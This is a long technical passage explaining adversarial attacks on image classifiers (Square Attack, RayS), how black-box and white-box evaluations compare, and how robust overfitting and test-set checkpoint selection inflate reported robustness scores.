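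Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, avoids gradients altogether. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, based it on random search, which proposes a random change and keeps it only if it helps. Under an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Cover the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, move each of the three colour channels up or down by the full ε, at random.
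2. Query the network and compute the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. A negative margin means that the attack has succeeded.
3. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose a sign at random and set every value in the square to the original plus ε or the original minus ε.
4. Query again. Keep the new square if the margin fell, and undo it otherwise.
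5. Repeat with ever smaller squares until the network makes a mistake or the queries run out.

Suppose the network gives "cat" a score of 0.60 and "dog" 0.25, for a margin of 0.35. If a square changes these scores to 0.55 and 0.30, the margin falls to 0.25 and the attack keeps the square. If the next square changes them to 0.58 and 0.27, the margin rises to 0.31 and the attack discards that square.

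The starting size of the squares is the only setting that Andriushchenko and colleagues leave to the user. For CIFAR-10, their first squares cover 30% of the image and are 18 pixels on a side. In a run of 10,000 queries, the area halves after queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. The side shrinks to 12 pixels after 10 queries, to 6 after 200, and to a single pixel near the end. Shrinking the squares plays the same role as shrinking the step size in APGD.

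Square Attack only tries the two ends of each colour value's allowed range, because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually push nearly every value to one of them. With a limit of 8, a colour value of 100 becomes either 92 or 108. The attack changes pixels in squares because the first layer of a convolutional network applies small square filters across the image. If the attacker may change 16 pixels, a 4 × 4 square completely covers four positions of a 3 × 3 filter, while a 2 × 8 strip covers none. In a test on an undefended ImageNet network, squares with one sign per colour channel took 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for scattered pixels with independent signs.

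An ℓ2 budget needs a different update because it limits the combined change across all pixel values. The ℓ2 version of the attack picks two windows at random, removes the change from one, and uses the freed budget in the other.

### Access to the predicted label only

An attacker who sees only the predicted label gets no feedback from most small changes to an image, because the label stays the same. Label-only attacks therefore look for an image at the boundary where the label changes, and try to move it closer to the original photograph. Boundary Attack, a 2018 method by Brendel and colleagues, does this by taking a random walk along the boundary.

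*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) replaced the walk with a search over directions. A direction is a list of 3,072 signs, one for each colour value. Moving a distance $r$ in that direction changes every value by $r$ steps, up or down according to its sign. RayS searches for the direction in which the label changes at the shortest distance. The attack succeeds once that distance is within the budget.

RayS starts with all signs positive, then flips them in blocks, first the whole list, then each half, each quarter, and so on down to single values. Suppose the best direction so far reaches a wrong label after 20 steps. RayS flips one block and queries the network once, 20 steps along the new direction. If the output is still "cat", RayS undoes the flip and moves to the next block. If the output is "dog", the new direction may reach a wrong label in fewer steps, so RayS tests the midpoint at 10 steps,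 then 15 or 5 depending on the result, and keeps halving the interval until it locates the change of label.

The single-query check keeps the number of queries low, since most flips do not help. If the label changes at a shorter distance but has changed back by 20 steps, RayS discards a good direction. One pass from the whole list down to single values takes 7,167 checks, plus the queries used to halve intervals.

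RayS made an undefended seven-layer CIFAR-10 network misclassify 99.8% of 1,000 images it had originally classified correctly, with a cap of 10,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.031. Its successful attacks took a median of about 344 queries. HopSkipJump, an improved form of Boundary Attack, succeeded on 99.7% of the images with a median of 714 queries, and white-box PGD succeeded on all of them. Hiding an undefended network's weights and scores therefore slows an attack but barely reduces its success rate.

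The choice of attack matters much more on a robust network. Chen and Gu allowed 40,000 queries per image against an adversarially trained network with a clean accuracy of 87.4%. HopSkipJump left 76.8% of the images correctly classified, RayS left 54.0%, and 100 steps of PGD left 50.6%. A paper that used only HopSkipJump could have overstated this network's robust accuracy by 26 percentage points.

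### Why black-box scores are usually higher

The best white-box attack is always at least as strong as the best black-box attack, but a particular black-box attack may be stronger than a particular white-box attack. White-box attacks are normally stronger on networks with useful gradients.

Dong and colleagues tested eight CIFAR-10 models with several attacks of each type at a budget of 8/255, allowing score-based attacks 20,000 queries. The table shows six of these models: the undefended network, the two adversarially trained ones, and three with other defenses. Those defenses are JPEG compression of the input, random self-ensemble (which adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions), and adaptive diversity promoting (which trains several networks to make different mistakes). Each entry is the lowest accuracy under any single attack of that type.

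| Model | Clean | White-box | Transfer | Score-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 70.5% | 55.8% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 23.5% | 59.8% | 48.6% |
| Adaptive diversity promoting | 94.1% | 12.2% | 70.4% | 2.4% |

The undefended network looks as robust as the adversarially trained ones when judged by transfer attacks alone. An undefended substitute might have fooled it more often, but a reader who saw only the 70.3% could not have known that the true figure was zero. Dong and colleagues also made the transfer attacks shorter, running their basic iterative attack (PGD without a random start) for 10 steps on the substitute, compared with 20 in the white-box tests.

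A stronger white-box comparison comes from Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. (This is a study of training settings, separate from the defence by Pang and colleagues that AutoAttack broke completely.) They ran AutoAttack and RayS on the same two adversarially trained networks, a small ResNet-18 and a much larger WRN-34-10:

| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | RayS |
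|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% | 53.34% |
| WRN-34-10 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% | 60.07% |

The RayS score is 4.8 points higher than the AutoAttack score on the small network and 7.9 points higher on the large one, so no fixed correction can convert a RayS score into an AutoAttack score. The apparent benefit of the larger network also depends on the attack. It is 3.7 points under AutoAttack and 6.7 points under RayS.

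These differences are large compared with the gaps between published defences. On RobustBench's April 2026 ℓ∞ leaderboard, an accuracy of 60.07% would rank 33rd and 52.19% would rank 71st. If one paper reported the RayS score for WRN-34-10 and another reported an AutoAttack score of 55% for its own network, WRN-34-10 would seem to lead by five points despite being the weaker network.

Pang and colleagues measured all these scores on the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy. Their comparison therefore shows how the attacks differ on one checkpoint, but not whether accuracy under RayS falls as much as accuracy under PGD later in training.

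The attack success rates reported in black-box papers can also be misread. Dong and colleagues calculate the success rate of an untargeted attack only over images that the network classified correctly before the attack. If $C$ is the clean accuracy and $s$ the success rate, accuracy under attack is therefore $C(1-s)$. A network with a clean accuracy of 85% and an attack success rate of 40% has an accuracy under attack of 51%, not the 60% obtained by subtracting 40% from 100%.

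The mix of target networks also affects average results. *BlackboxBench* (2023) is a benchmark of black-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, it tests query attacks on four ordinary networks and two adversarially trained ones, and transfer attacks on eight ordinary networks and one adversarially trained one. Averages over these targets mostly measure how well attacks work on undefended networks, so a reader interested in defences needs separate results for the adversarially trained networks.

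### When the black-box attack does better

When a black-box attack gives lower robust accuracy than a white-box attack, the white-box attack was too weak, and masked gradients are one likely cause. Chen and Gu used RayS to check for this in five CIFAR-10 defences. Two were ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, and the other three were defences from 2019 and 2020 that had reported higher robust accuracy. Of these three, sensible adversarial training stops each training attack as soon as it fools the network, feature scattering generates the training attacks without using labels, and adversarial interpolation changes both the images and their labels.

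| Defence | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | PGD with CW loss, 100 steps | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

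All three newer defences look more robust than adversarial training and TRADES under PGD, but less robust under RayS. The reversal is far too large to be due to chance in the selection of the 1,000 test images.

Square Attack did not expose the problem as clearly, even though it uses no gradient. Its results stay within about a point of those from white-box PGD with the CW loss, which compares the same two class scores as Square Attack's margin loss. Chen and Gu suggest that both attacks are weaker because they rely on a loss that poorly reflects how close an image is to being misclassified. RayS instead measures the distance to a wrong label directly.

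RayS did not find the full extent of the weakness either. RobustBench lists AutoAttack scores of 34.22% for sensible adversarial training, 36.64% for feature scattering and 36.45% for adversarial interpolation, about 8 to 10 points below the RayS scores. The clean accuracies differ slightly, so the saved networks may not be identical, but RayS seems to have detected the overestimate without measuring its size accurately.

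A black-box attack can also win because the white-box attack was too short. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, the best score-based attack reduced the accuracy of TRADES to 55.8%, compared with 56.8% for the best white-box attack. The white-box attack ran for only 20 steps without restarts, which could easily explain the gap. A more thorough white-box attack can reverse such a result, as it did for logit squeezing, a 2018 defence that penalises large logits. At a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 27.0% accuracy under one run of PGD and 7.2% under Square Attack, but PGD with 100 restarts reduced it to 1.7%. The model's gradients could lead PGD to harmful changes, but only from some starting points.

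k-Winners-Take-All is a harder case for gradient attacks. Because it sets all but the largest signals in each layer to zero, a tiny change in the image can switch signals on or off and make the output jump. The gradient describes the output up to the next jump and nothing beyond it. Random search only compares outputs, so the jumps matter less. This fits Croce and Hein's results, in which Square Attack brought accuracy about 12 points lower than the best white-box part of AutoAttack did.

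The size of that reversal justified further attacks. Evaluators for RobustBench added an APGD run and 30 restarts of Square Attack, which lowered the score from 18.50% to 7.40%. Each restart draws new stripes and squares, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. The longer test broke 1,110 of the 1,850 images that had survived AutoAttack, though the leaderboard does not give separate counts for the two attacks. It also lists an adaptive evaluation that reached 0.16% on a different network with the same defence, so 7.40% may still be well above the true value.

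The Stable Neural ODE defence, which adds a component based on differential equations to an existing network, was vulnerable to a transfer attack. The evaluators ran APGD on the original network to create additional test images, which lowered the defended network's score from 71.28% to 64.20%. These images fooled the defended network on 708 photographs that had resisted all four parts of AutoAttack, including Square Attack.

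This transfer attack was much more effective than those in the 2017 challenge because the substitute was much closer to the target. The challenge's entrants used a network trained separately from the secret one, whereas here the substitute was the original network on which the defence was built. That network still had useful gradients, and image changes computed from them also fooled the defended version. Choosing such a substitute requires white-box knowledge, so the result belongs in a white-box evaluation even though the adversarial images were computed on another network.

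Passing a black-box check is much weaker evidence than failing one. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) cited the rule that gradients are masked if black-box attacks are stronger than white-box ones, and presented transfer tests as evidence that its network did not mask gradients. The network classified 49.10% of the images correctly under a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 0.03. RobustBench lists a network from the same paper at 0.28% under AutoAttack. The two networks may not be the same checkpoint, but either way, transfer attacks that do worse than PGD cannot show that PGD was strong, because both may be weak.

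Randomised defences can make a query attack fail for a reason that has little to do with robustness. Random self-ensemble gives slightly different scores each time it is run on the same image, so the attacker cannot tell whether a change in score came from the altered pixels or from the noise. Dong and colleagues measured its accuracy at 79.7% under the NES query attack, 6.4 points below its clean accuracy, but at 23.5% under their white-box attack, which averaged the gradient over the randomness.

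## Training runs followed past their best checkpoint

Checkpoints from a single training run can get very different scores under the same attack. Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, training for 200 epochs and plotting robust test error throughout. They used a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10 (WRN-28-10), which means each layer has 10 times the usual number of channels. They trained and tested the network with PGD-10, using steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, so a change of attack can't explain a rise in test error.

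### The shape of the curve

Robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. It then rose and averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs, which is about 820 more test images misclassified under attack. Meanwhile, robust error on the training images kept falling.

Clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end of training, even though the network became much worse at classifying attacked images. Someone who tracked only clean accuracy and training loss would have seen no sign of a problem and kept the final weights.

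Under an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, robust error rose from a low of 28.4% to 31.1% by the end of training. This 2.7-point increase is much smaller than the 8.2-point increase under the ℓ∞ budget, but the threat model may not be the only reason, because Rice and colleagues used the smaller ResNet-18 for the ℓ2 run and WRN-28-10 for the ℓ∞ run.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on other datasets. Under ℓ∞ attacks, robust error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. On ImageNet it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%, but this result is less clean because they continued training a published model instead of starting from scratch, and the error varied widely near the end. Its standard deviation over the last five epochs was 8.9 points, compared with 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

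### Learning-rate schedules and network width

The best checkpoint comes just after a sudden drop in the learning rate, so a gentler schedule might avoid the decline that follows. Rice and colleagues tried four alternatives on ResNet-18. One lowered the rate in small steps over 500 epochs, one lowered it linearly between epochs 100 and 150, and one followed a cosine curve down to zero. The fourth, a cyclic schedule, raised the rate to 0.2 over the first 40% of the run and then lowered it to zero.

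The smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but robust overfitting still occurred, and none matched the standard schedule's lowest error. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding the problem because its best checkpoint fell near the end of the run. When Rice and colleagues extended it to 300 epochs, both the best and the final error got worse. A schedule can therefore make the final checkpoint look good by ending before much of the overfitting occurs.

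On ResNet-18, the standard schedule, which drops the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100, gave a best robust error of 46.7%. Moving the drop to epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 made little difference, with best errors between 46.9% and 47.4%. Changing the learning rates had a larger effect. A starting rate of 0.5 raised the best error to 51.0%, while a drop to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered it to 46.0%. Robust overfitting followed in all of these runs.

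The SVHN runs suggest that overfitting depends more on the learning rate being low than on it dropping. They started at 0.01, the rate that CIFAR-10 runs reach only after epoch 100, and began overfitting before any drop. In the ℓ2 run, robust test error was already rising after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues conclude that SVHN training started below the learning rate at which overfitting sets in.

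Widening the network reduced robust error, even though extra width, like longer training, lets a network fit the training data more closely. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%. The wider network's robust error still rose by 7.0 points between its best and final checkpoints.

As network width increased, robust error at the end of training first fell, then rose, then fell again beyond a width factor of about 5. This pattern, known as double descent, also occurs in ordinary training, where researchers often cite it to explain why very large networks don't overfit. Rice and colleagues found double descent across widths and robust overfitting across epochs in the same set of runs, so double descent does not rule out robust overfitting.

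### TRADES and PGD training at the same checkpoint

A fall of several points late in training is large enough to change which of two methods looks better. TRADES, which tries to balance clean and robust error, had a reputation as a substantial improvement on PGD adversarial training. Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with both methods and recorded their ℓ∞ robust error at the best and final checkpoints:

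| Training method | Best-test checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% | 5.6 points |

Suppose a paper reports TRADES at its best checkpoint and PGD training at its final one. TRADES then appears to lower robust error by 6.4 points, from 51.4% to 45.0%. But PGD training is ahead by 1.8 points when both methods use their best checkpoint, and TRADES is ahead by only 0.8 points when both use their final one.

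The apparent gain of 6.4 points from TRADES over PGD training comes entirely from the choice of checkpoint. Using the best checkpoint of PGD training instead of the final one lowers error by 8.2 points, and switching from that checkpoint to TRADES raises it by 1.8.

TRADES's lead of 0.8 points over PGD training at the final checkpoint is uncertain. Rice and colleagues report a final error of 50.6% for TRADES twice, once beside a best error of 45.0% from their own attack and once beside a best error of 44.1% from the attack in the TRADES code. It is unclear which attack produced the 50.6%. If it was the TRADES attack, which is about a point weaker, their own attack would probably have given a figure close to the 51.4% for PGD training.

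The TRADES attack takes 20 steps, twice as many as PGD-10, but finds fewer adversarial examples, so results under the two attacks need separate comparisons. Under the TRADES attack, the best error was 42.3% for PGD training and 44.1% for TRADES training, again a difference of 1.8 points. The TRADES paper had reported 43.4% under this attack. The introduction of Rice and colleagues' paper compares that figure with the 43.2% for PGD training under PGD-10, which makes the two methods look almost equal.

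The abstract of Rice and colleagues' paper claims more broadly that early stopping lets PGD training match the gains of virtually all recent methods. Its introduction names TRADES, logit pairing, feature denoising and matrix estimation, but of these four, they retrained only TRADES. For the other three, the claim relies on comparisons with published numbers, which may come from different networks and attacks as well as different checkpoints.

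### How TRADES chose its checkpoint

Rice and colleagues write that TRADES "relies heavily" on the best test-set performance of an earlier checkpoint to reach its top result. They add in an appendix footnote that the TRADES paper describes a run of 100 epochs with learning-rate drops at epochs 75 and 90, while the released code uses the same schedule but stops at epoch 76, one epoch after the first drop.

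Stopping at a fixed epoch differs from searching a finished run for its best test score, because the code applies the same rule however the test scores turn out. The code does not show how its developers chose epoch 76. The test set indirectly influenced the result if they chose that number after looking at test curves from earlier runs, but not if they chose it from validation images or in advance.

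In Rice and colleagues' reproduction, the checkpoint just after the first learning-rate drop also had the best test score of all 100 epochs. Stopping at that fixed point and choosing the checkpoint with the best test score therefore select nearly the same network, and readers can't tell from the published score alone which rule was used. The distinction matters for selection bias but not for comparing methods, because under either rule the published TRADES network came from near the peak of its run. A fair baseline should also come from near the peak of its own run.

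The shorter schedule also hides part of the decline. Rice and colleagues used TRADES to train a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet, each on the original 100-epoch TRADES schedule and on the 200-epoch one. Robust overfitting appeared in three of the four combinations. The exception was ResNet-18 on the 100-epoch schedule, where the run ended before the small network had converged. Researchers who trained only this combination could report that TRADES does not overfit.

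### Training images that the network cannot learn robustly

The learning curves show when robustness declines but not why. One explanation starts with the training images that a network still gets wrong at its best checkpoint. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks for each of several architectures, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They call a CIFAR-10 training image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks of an architecture misclassify it when each is at its peak robust accuracy.

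ResNet-18 had 5,217 such images, about a tenth of the training set. The small MobileNet-V2 had 8,979, and the much larger WRN-34-10 had only 1,559. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so the difficulty depends on what the architecture can represent, and wrong labels or damaged photographs can't explain most of them.

Lee and Chung argue that these images cause robust overfitting in the following way. Early in training, the network learns features that work for most images, so the loss on those images becomes small and they have little further effect on the weights. The loss on the unlearnable images stays large because the network cannot represent the features that would classify them robustly. Their gradients keep changing the weights until the network fits them by memorizing accidental details. An attacker can then add similar details to a new image and overpower the features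 that the network learned correctly. This would explain how a test image that resisted attack at the best checkpoint can lose its robustness later.

They prove a version of this for a simplified two-layer network with two classes. If every training image has a learnable feature, the robust error on new images approaches zero. If a small number of training images have only a feature that the network cannot represent, that error rises to at least about one half, which is no better than guessing. The new images in the proof all have the learnable feature, so training on the difficult images raises the error on easy ones. Because the proof assumes that the network can't represent the second feature, it shows that such images could cause overfitting, but not that they do so in real networks.

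Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 made up of learnable images, and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images increased, robust test accuracy fell further and the gap between training and test accuracy widened. This is a stronger test than observing an ordinary run, because it changes the suspected cause and keeps the method the same. However, the training sets were unusually small, since only 21,899 of the usual 50,000 images counted as learnable for ResNet-18.

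A second test used adversarial distillation, which trains a "student" network to match the class probabilities of an already robust "teacher" instead of the usual labels, which put all the probability on one class. Lee and Chung compared a teacher that was almost certain about the unlearnable images with one that spread its probability over several classes, and trained students with five distillation methods. Students of the confident teacher lost an average of 7.23 points between their best and final checkpoints, compared with 0.53 points for students of the uncertain teacher.

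The confident teacher was more robust, scoring 66.10% under AutoAttack against the other teacher's 57.71%. Yet its students finished at an average of 40.68% under AutoAttack, about ten points below the other teacher's students. The two teachers also differ in architecture and training, so this pair alone can't establish that confidence on the unlearnable images caused the gap. Across a wider set of published teachers, students tended to do better when their teachers were less certain about these images, which supports that explanation.

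The effect of network size doesn't fit this explanation well. If unlearnable images cause the decline, larger networks should decline less because they have fewer of them. This held in Rice and colleagues' runs at width factors 10 and 20, where the losses were 8.2 and 7.0 points. But WRN-34-10 often loses more robustness late in training than ResNet-18, even though it has less than a third as many unlearnable images. Larger networks can also memorize more easily, which may outweigh having fewer images to memorize.

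Work on ordinary training suggests that such memorization can persist. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) stopped training a network on the images it classified with high confidence, starting after the first learning-rate drop, and the network's loss on those images rose by only about 0.01. The paper also reports that in adversarial training, networks become highly confident about the clean and attacked versions of an image at the same time, and it treats both effects as one process of "over-memorisation".

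### Features that several classes share

Another explanation concerns which features the network relies on. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, distinguish features that belong to one class from features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, appear on both automobiles and trucks, so they separate these two classes from the other eight but not from each other.

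To measure how much a network uses shared features, Wei and colleagues look at its last layer, which computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of internal features. They attack the test images of each class and record how much each feature contributes on average to the logit of that class. This gives one list of contributions per class. They then compute the cosine similarity $C_{ij}$ between the lists for classes $i$ and $j$, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common, and add up the positive values:

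$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \neq j} \max(C_{ij},\, 0)$$

With ten classes the sum has 90 terms, so the class attribution similarity (CAS) can range from 0 to 90. For a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255, CAS was 16.7 after ten epochs, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the end of training. Robust accuracy at the same points was 36.9%, 47.8% and 42.5%. The network appears to learn shared features up to its best checkpoint and lose many of them afterwards.

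Wei and colleagues also examined test images that the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack but the last one misclassified. They used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. For one automobile, the best checkpoint used most of the car, including a wheel, while the last relied on the curve of the roof. For other images, the last checkpoint relied on a single feature, such as a deer's antlers or a horse's mane. These examples are easy to understand but few, and saliency maps show only roughly how a network calculates its prediction.

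Training on the usual labels pushes the network to drop features that classes share. In an image of an automobile, wheels raise the logits for both "automobile" and "truck", and the training loss penalizes any probability on "truck". This penalty matters little while the loss is large, but once the loss is small, removing the shared feature is one of the few ways left to lower it.

A small mathematical model makes the conflict more exact. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one feature shared with each of the others. Every feature, when present, has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The network gives weight $w_1$ to class-specific features and $w_2$ to shared ones, and the attacker can shift each feature by $\varepsilon$. Under attack, the correct class leads a given rival by

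$$w_1(s - 2\varepsilon) + w_2(c - 2\varepsilon)$$

where $s$ is the image's class-specific feature and $c$ is the shared feature that the rival lacks. The attacker gains 2ε on each feature by weakening the evidence for the correct class and adding evidence for the rival.

The training loss depends on the closest rival, and each of the two rivals lacks a different shared feature. The loss therefore depends on the smaller of two random values of $c$, and this smaller value averages $\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. Raising $w_2$ lowers the average loss only if $2\varepsilon < \mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, while raising $w_1$ lowers it whenever $2\varepsilon < \mu$. For budgets between these two thresholds, training keeps the class-specific features and drops the shared ones completely.

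Dropping the features weighted by $w_2$ makes the network less robust. For example, when μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, training sets $w_2$ to zero because 0.8 is more than 0.72. Under attack, the correct class then scores higher than a given incorrect class about 66% of the time. This would rise to about 71% if the network gave both kinds of feature equal weight, because two independent pieces of evidence are more reliable than one.

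The model explains why a lower loss can come with lower robust accuracy, but not why the gap between training and test accuracy grows. It has no separate training set, so dropping the shared features would also reduce accuracy on training images. In a real run, training accuracy keeps rising. Wei and colleagues therefore add memorization to their account, which brings it closer to Lee and Chung's, where memorization is the main cause.

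The measurements also show that shared features can't fully explain robustness. The final network scored lower on CAS than the network at epoch 10 (9.0 compared with 16.7), but it was 5.6 points more robust. Within one run, CAS and robustness fall together after the peak, but this alone does not show which change causes the other. Lee and Chung's experiment is better evidence of a cause because they varied the training images.

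Soft labels, which give some probability to several classes, reduce robust overfitting in both studies. Wei and colleagues attribute this to soft labels preserving shared features, while Lee and Chung attribute it to soft labels removing the pressure to memorize. Soft labels from an uncertain teacher would do both, so the result does not settle which explanation is right.

### The size of the perturbation budget

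The decline depends on the perturbation budget used in training. Wei and colleagues trained networks with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, and found little robust overfitting at 2/255 and more as the budget increased. The difference in CAS between the best and last checkpoints also grew with the budget, and was almost zero at 2/255. This agrees with their model, in which a larger budget is more likely to eliminate shared features.

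Beyond 8/255 the trend appears to reverse:

| Training budget | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

Wei and colleagues attribute the smaller falls in robust accuracy to networks learning fewer shared features when trained with very large budgets, which leaves fewer to lose. The best CAS does decrease, from 25.6 at 8/255 to 17.5 at 16/255. But the best robust accuracy is also lower at larger budgets, and the fall is about the same share of it at all three budgets. It is therefore doubtful that overfitting becomes milder and needs a special explanation.

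### Changing the optimizer

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most adversarial training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights along the gradient averaged over recent batches. Muon, a newer optimizer, first adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that no direction dominates it. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared the two on CIFAR-10 in runs of 100 epochs. Under ℓ∞ training with a budget of 8/255, they measured these robust accuracies:

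| Network | SGD, best | SGD, last | Muon, best | Muon, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45.81% | 41.73% | 43.86% | 43.68% |
| WRN-34-10 | 44.11% | 37.23% | 46.71% | 43.81% |
| WRN-34-20 | 41.12% | 39.17% | 46.58% | 46.76% |
| ViT-B | 30.97% | 26.15% | 30.36% | 19.93% |
| ViT-L | 34.26% | 25.61% | 31.79% | 23.03% |

Muon's effect on robust overfitting varies by network. The overfitting almost disappears on ResNet-18 and WRN-34-20 and shrinks by more than half on WRN-34-10. On ViT-B, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), it grows from 4.8 to 10.4 points. Yan and colleagues conclude that Muon does not remove the need for early stopping.

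The choice of checkpoint also changes the ranking of the optimizers. On ResNet-18, SGD leads Muon by about two points at the best checkpoint but trails it by about two points at the last. On ViT-B, the two are almost equal at their best checkpoints, but SGD leads by more than six points at the last. The tables don't show how much the results vary between repeated runs, so a two-point lead may not be reliable, though the six-point lead is more likely to be.

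Yan and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Robust accuracy under SAM did not fall on WRN-34-10 (46.08% at best and 46.20% at the end) or on ViT-B (28.08% and 28.52%). This fits another explanation in the literature, that robust overfitting occurs when training moves the weights into a region where small changes have large effects. On ViT-B, however, the best SAM checkpoint was about three points less robust than the best SGD checkpoint, so preventing the decline did not produce a better network than stopping SGD early.

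BETA-AT, a bilevel form of adversarial training in which the attack and the weight updates have separate objectives, gives a similar result. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, it avoids robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 and clearly outperforms other methods at the last checkpoint, but is only comparable to them when early stopping on validation images chooses the checkpoint. Comparing only final checkpoints would make this look like a large gain in robustness. For anyone who already stops early, the practical benefit is that the choice of checkpoint matters less.

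### Limits of a learning curve

A learning curve usually follows a single run. The ±0.41 that Rice and colleagues report with their final error of 51.4% is the variation over the last five epochs of one network, so it does not measure how much the result would change with another random seed. An increase of 8.2 points on one dataset, with similar increases on others, is too large and consistent to be due to the choice of seed, but the 0.8-point lead of TRADES over PGD training at the end of training could easily be.

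The curve also depends on the attack. Rice and colleagues plotted error under PGD-10, so their curve doesn't show whether the decline is larger or smaller under a stronger attack. Yan and colleagues attacked their SGD-trained WRN-34-10 with 100 steps of PGD and still found a decline, from 46.53% robust accuracy at the best checkpoint to 38.68% at the last. The best checkpoint may also differ between attacks.

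The gap between the best and final checkpoints depends on when the run ends. A 100-epoch TRADES run and a 200-epoch one can have almost the same peak score but very different final scores. The final score depends on how long the model was trained as much as on the method. Comparing final checkpoints is fair only if the schedules take both methods equally far past their peaks.

Selection bias also affects the lowest point on a test curve, so some of the 8.2-point gap may be luck. Late in the run, the score typically changed by only about 0.4 points from one epoch to the next, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Measuring the bias requires held-out images in addition to the test images, and Rice and colleagues used them in a separate run.

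## How much choosing a checkpoint on the test set inflates the score

Only part of the 8.2-point gap between the best-test and final checkpoints in the Wide ResNet run of Rice and colleagues can be an error. As before, write $\hat{A}$ for accuracy under attack on the 10,000 test images and $A$ for accuracy under the same attack on an endless supply of new images. Then

$$\hat{A}(\theta_{\text{best}}) - \hat{A}(\theta_{\text{final}}) = \big[A(\theta_{\text{best}}) - A(\theta_{\text{final}})\big] + \big[\hat{A}(\theta_{\text{best}}) - A(\theta_{\text{best}})\big] - \big[\hat{A}(\theta_{\text{final}}) - A(\theta_{\text{final}})\big]$$

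The difference between the two values of $A$ is a real gain, because the earlier network would also do better on new images. The middle bracket is the part of the best-test checkpoint's score that is due to chance in these test images, and its average is the selection bias. The last bracket averages to zero.

Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's final one produces a false gain, such as the apparent 6.4-point lead of TRADES over PGD training. This gain would remain even with an infinitely large test set, because it isn't due to chance.

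To measure the real gain from early stopping, researchers can choose the checkpoint without using the test images. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) reports results for ordinary adversarial training when the checkpoint is chosen using PGD-10 on held-out images and scored using AutoAttack on the test set. ResNet-18 scored 48.02% at the chosen checkpoint and 42.48% at the end of training, while WRN-34-10 scored 51.77% and 46.78%. Early stopping therefore gained 5.5 and 5.0 points without using the test images, so most of the late decline in robust accuracy is real.

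### The hold-out experiment

To check for selection bias, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest, and tracked its robust error on both the held-out images and the test images. The checkpoint chosen on the held-out images had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen on the test images, a difference of 20 test images.

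This 0.2-point gap includes both the selection bias and any real difference in quality between the two checkpoints. Selecting on 1,000 images is noisier than selecting on 10,000, so it will tend to pick a slightly worse network, and over many runs the gap would overstate the bias. The two figures may also come from different runs, since 46.7% is the best error that Rice and colleagues report for their standard ResNet-18 schedule. If so, the gap also includes any added error from training on 1,000 fewer images and the chance differences between runs.

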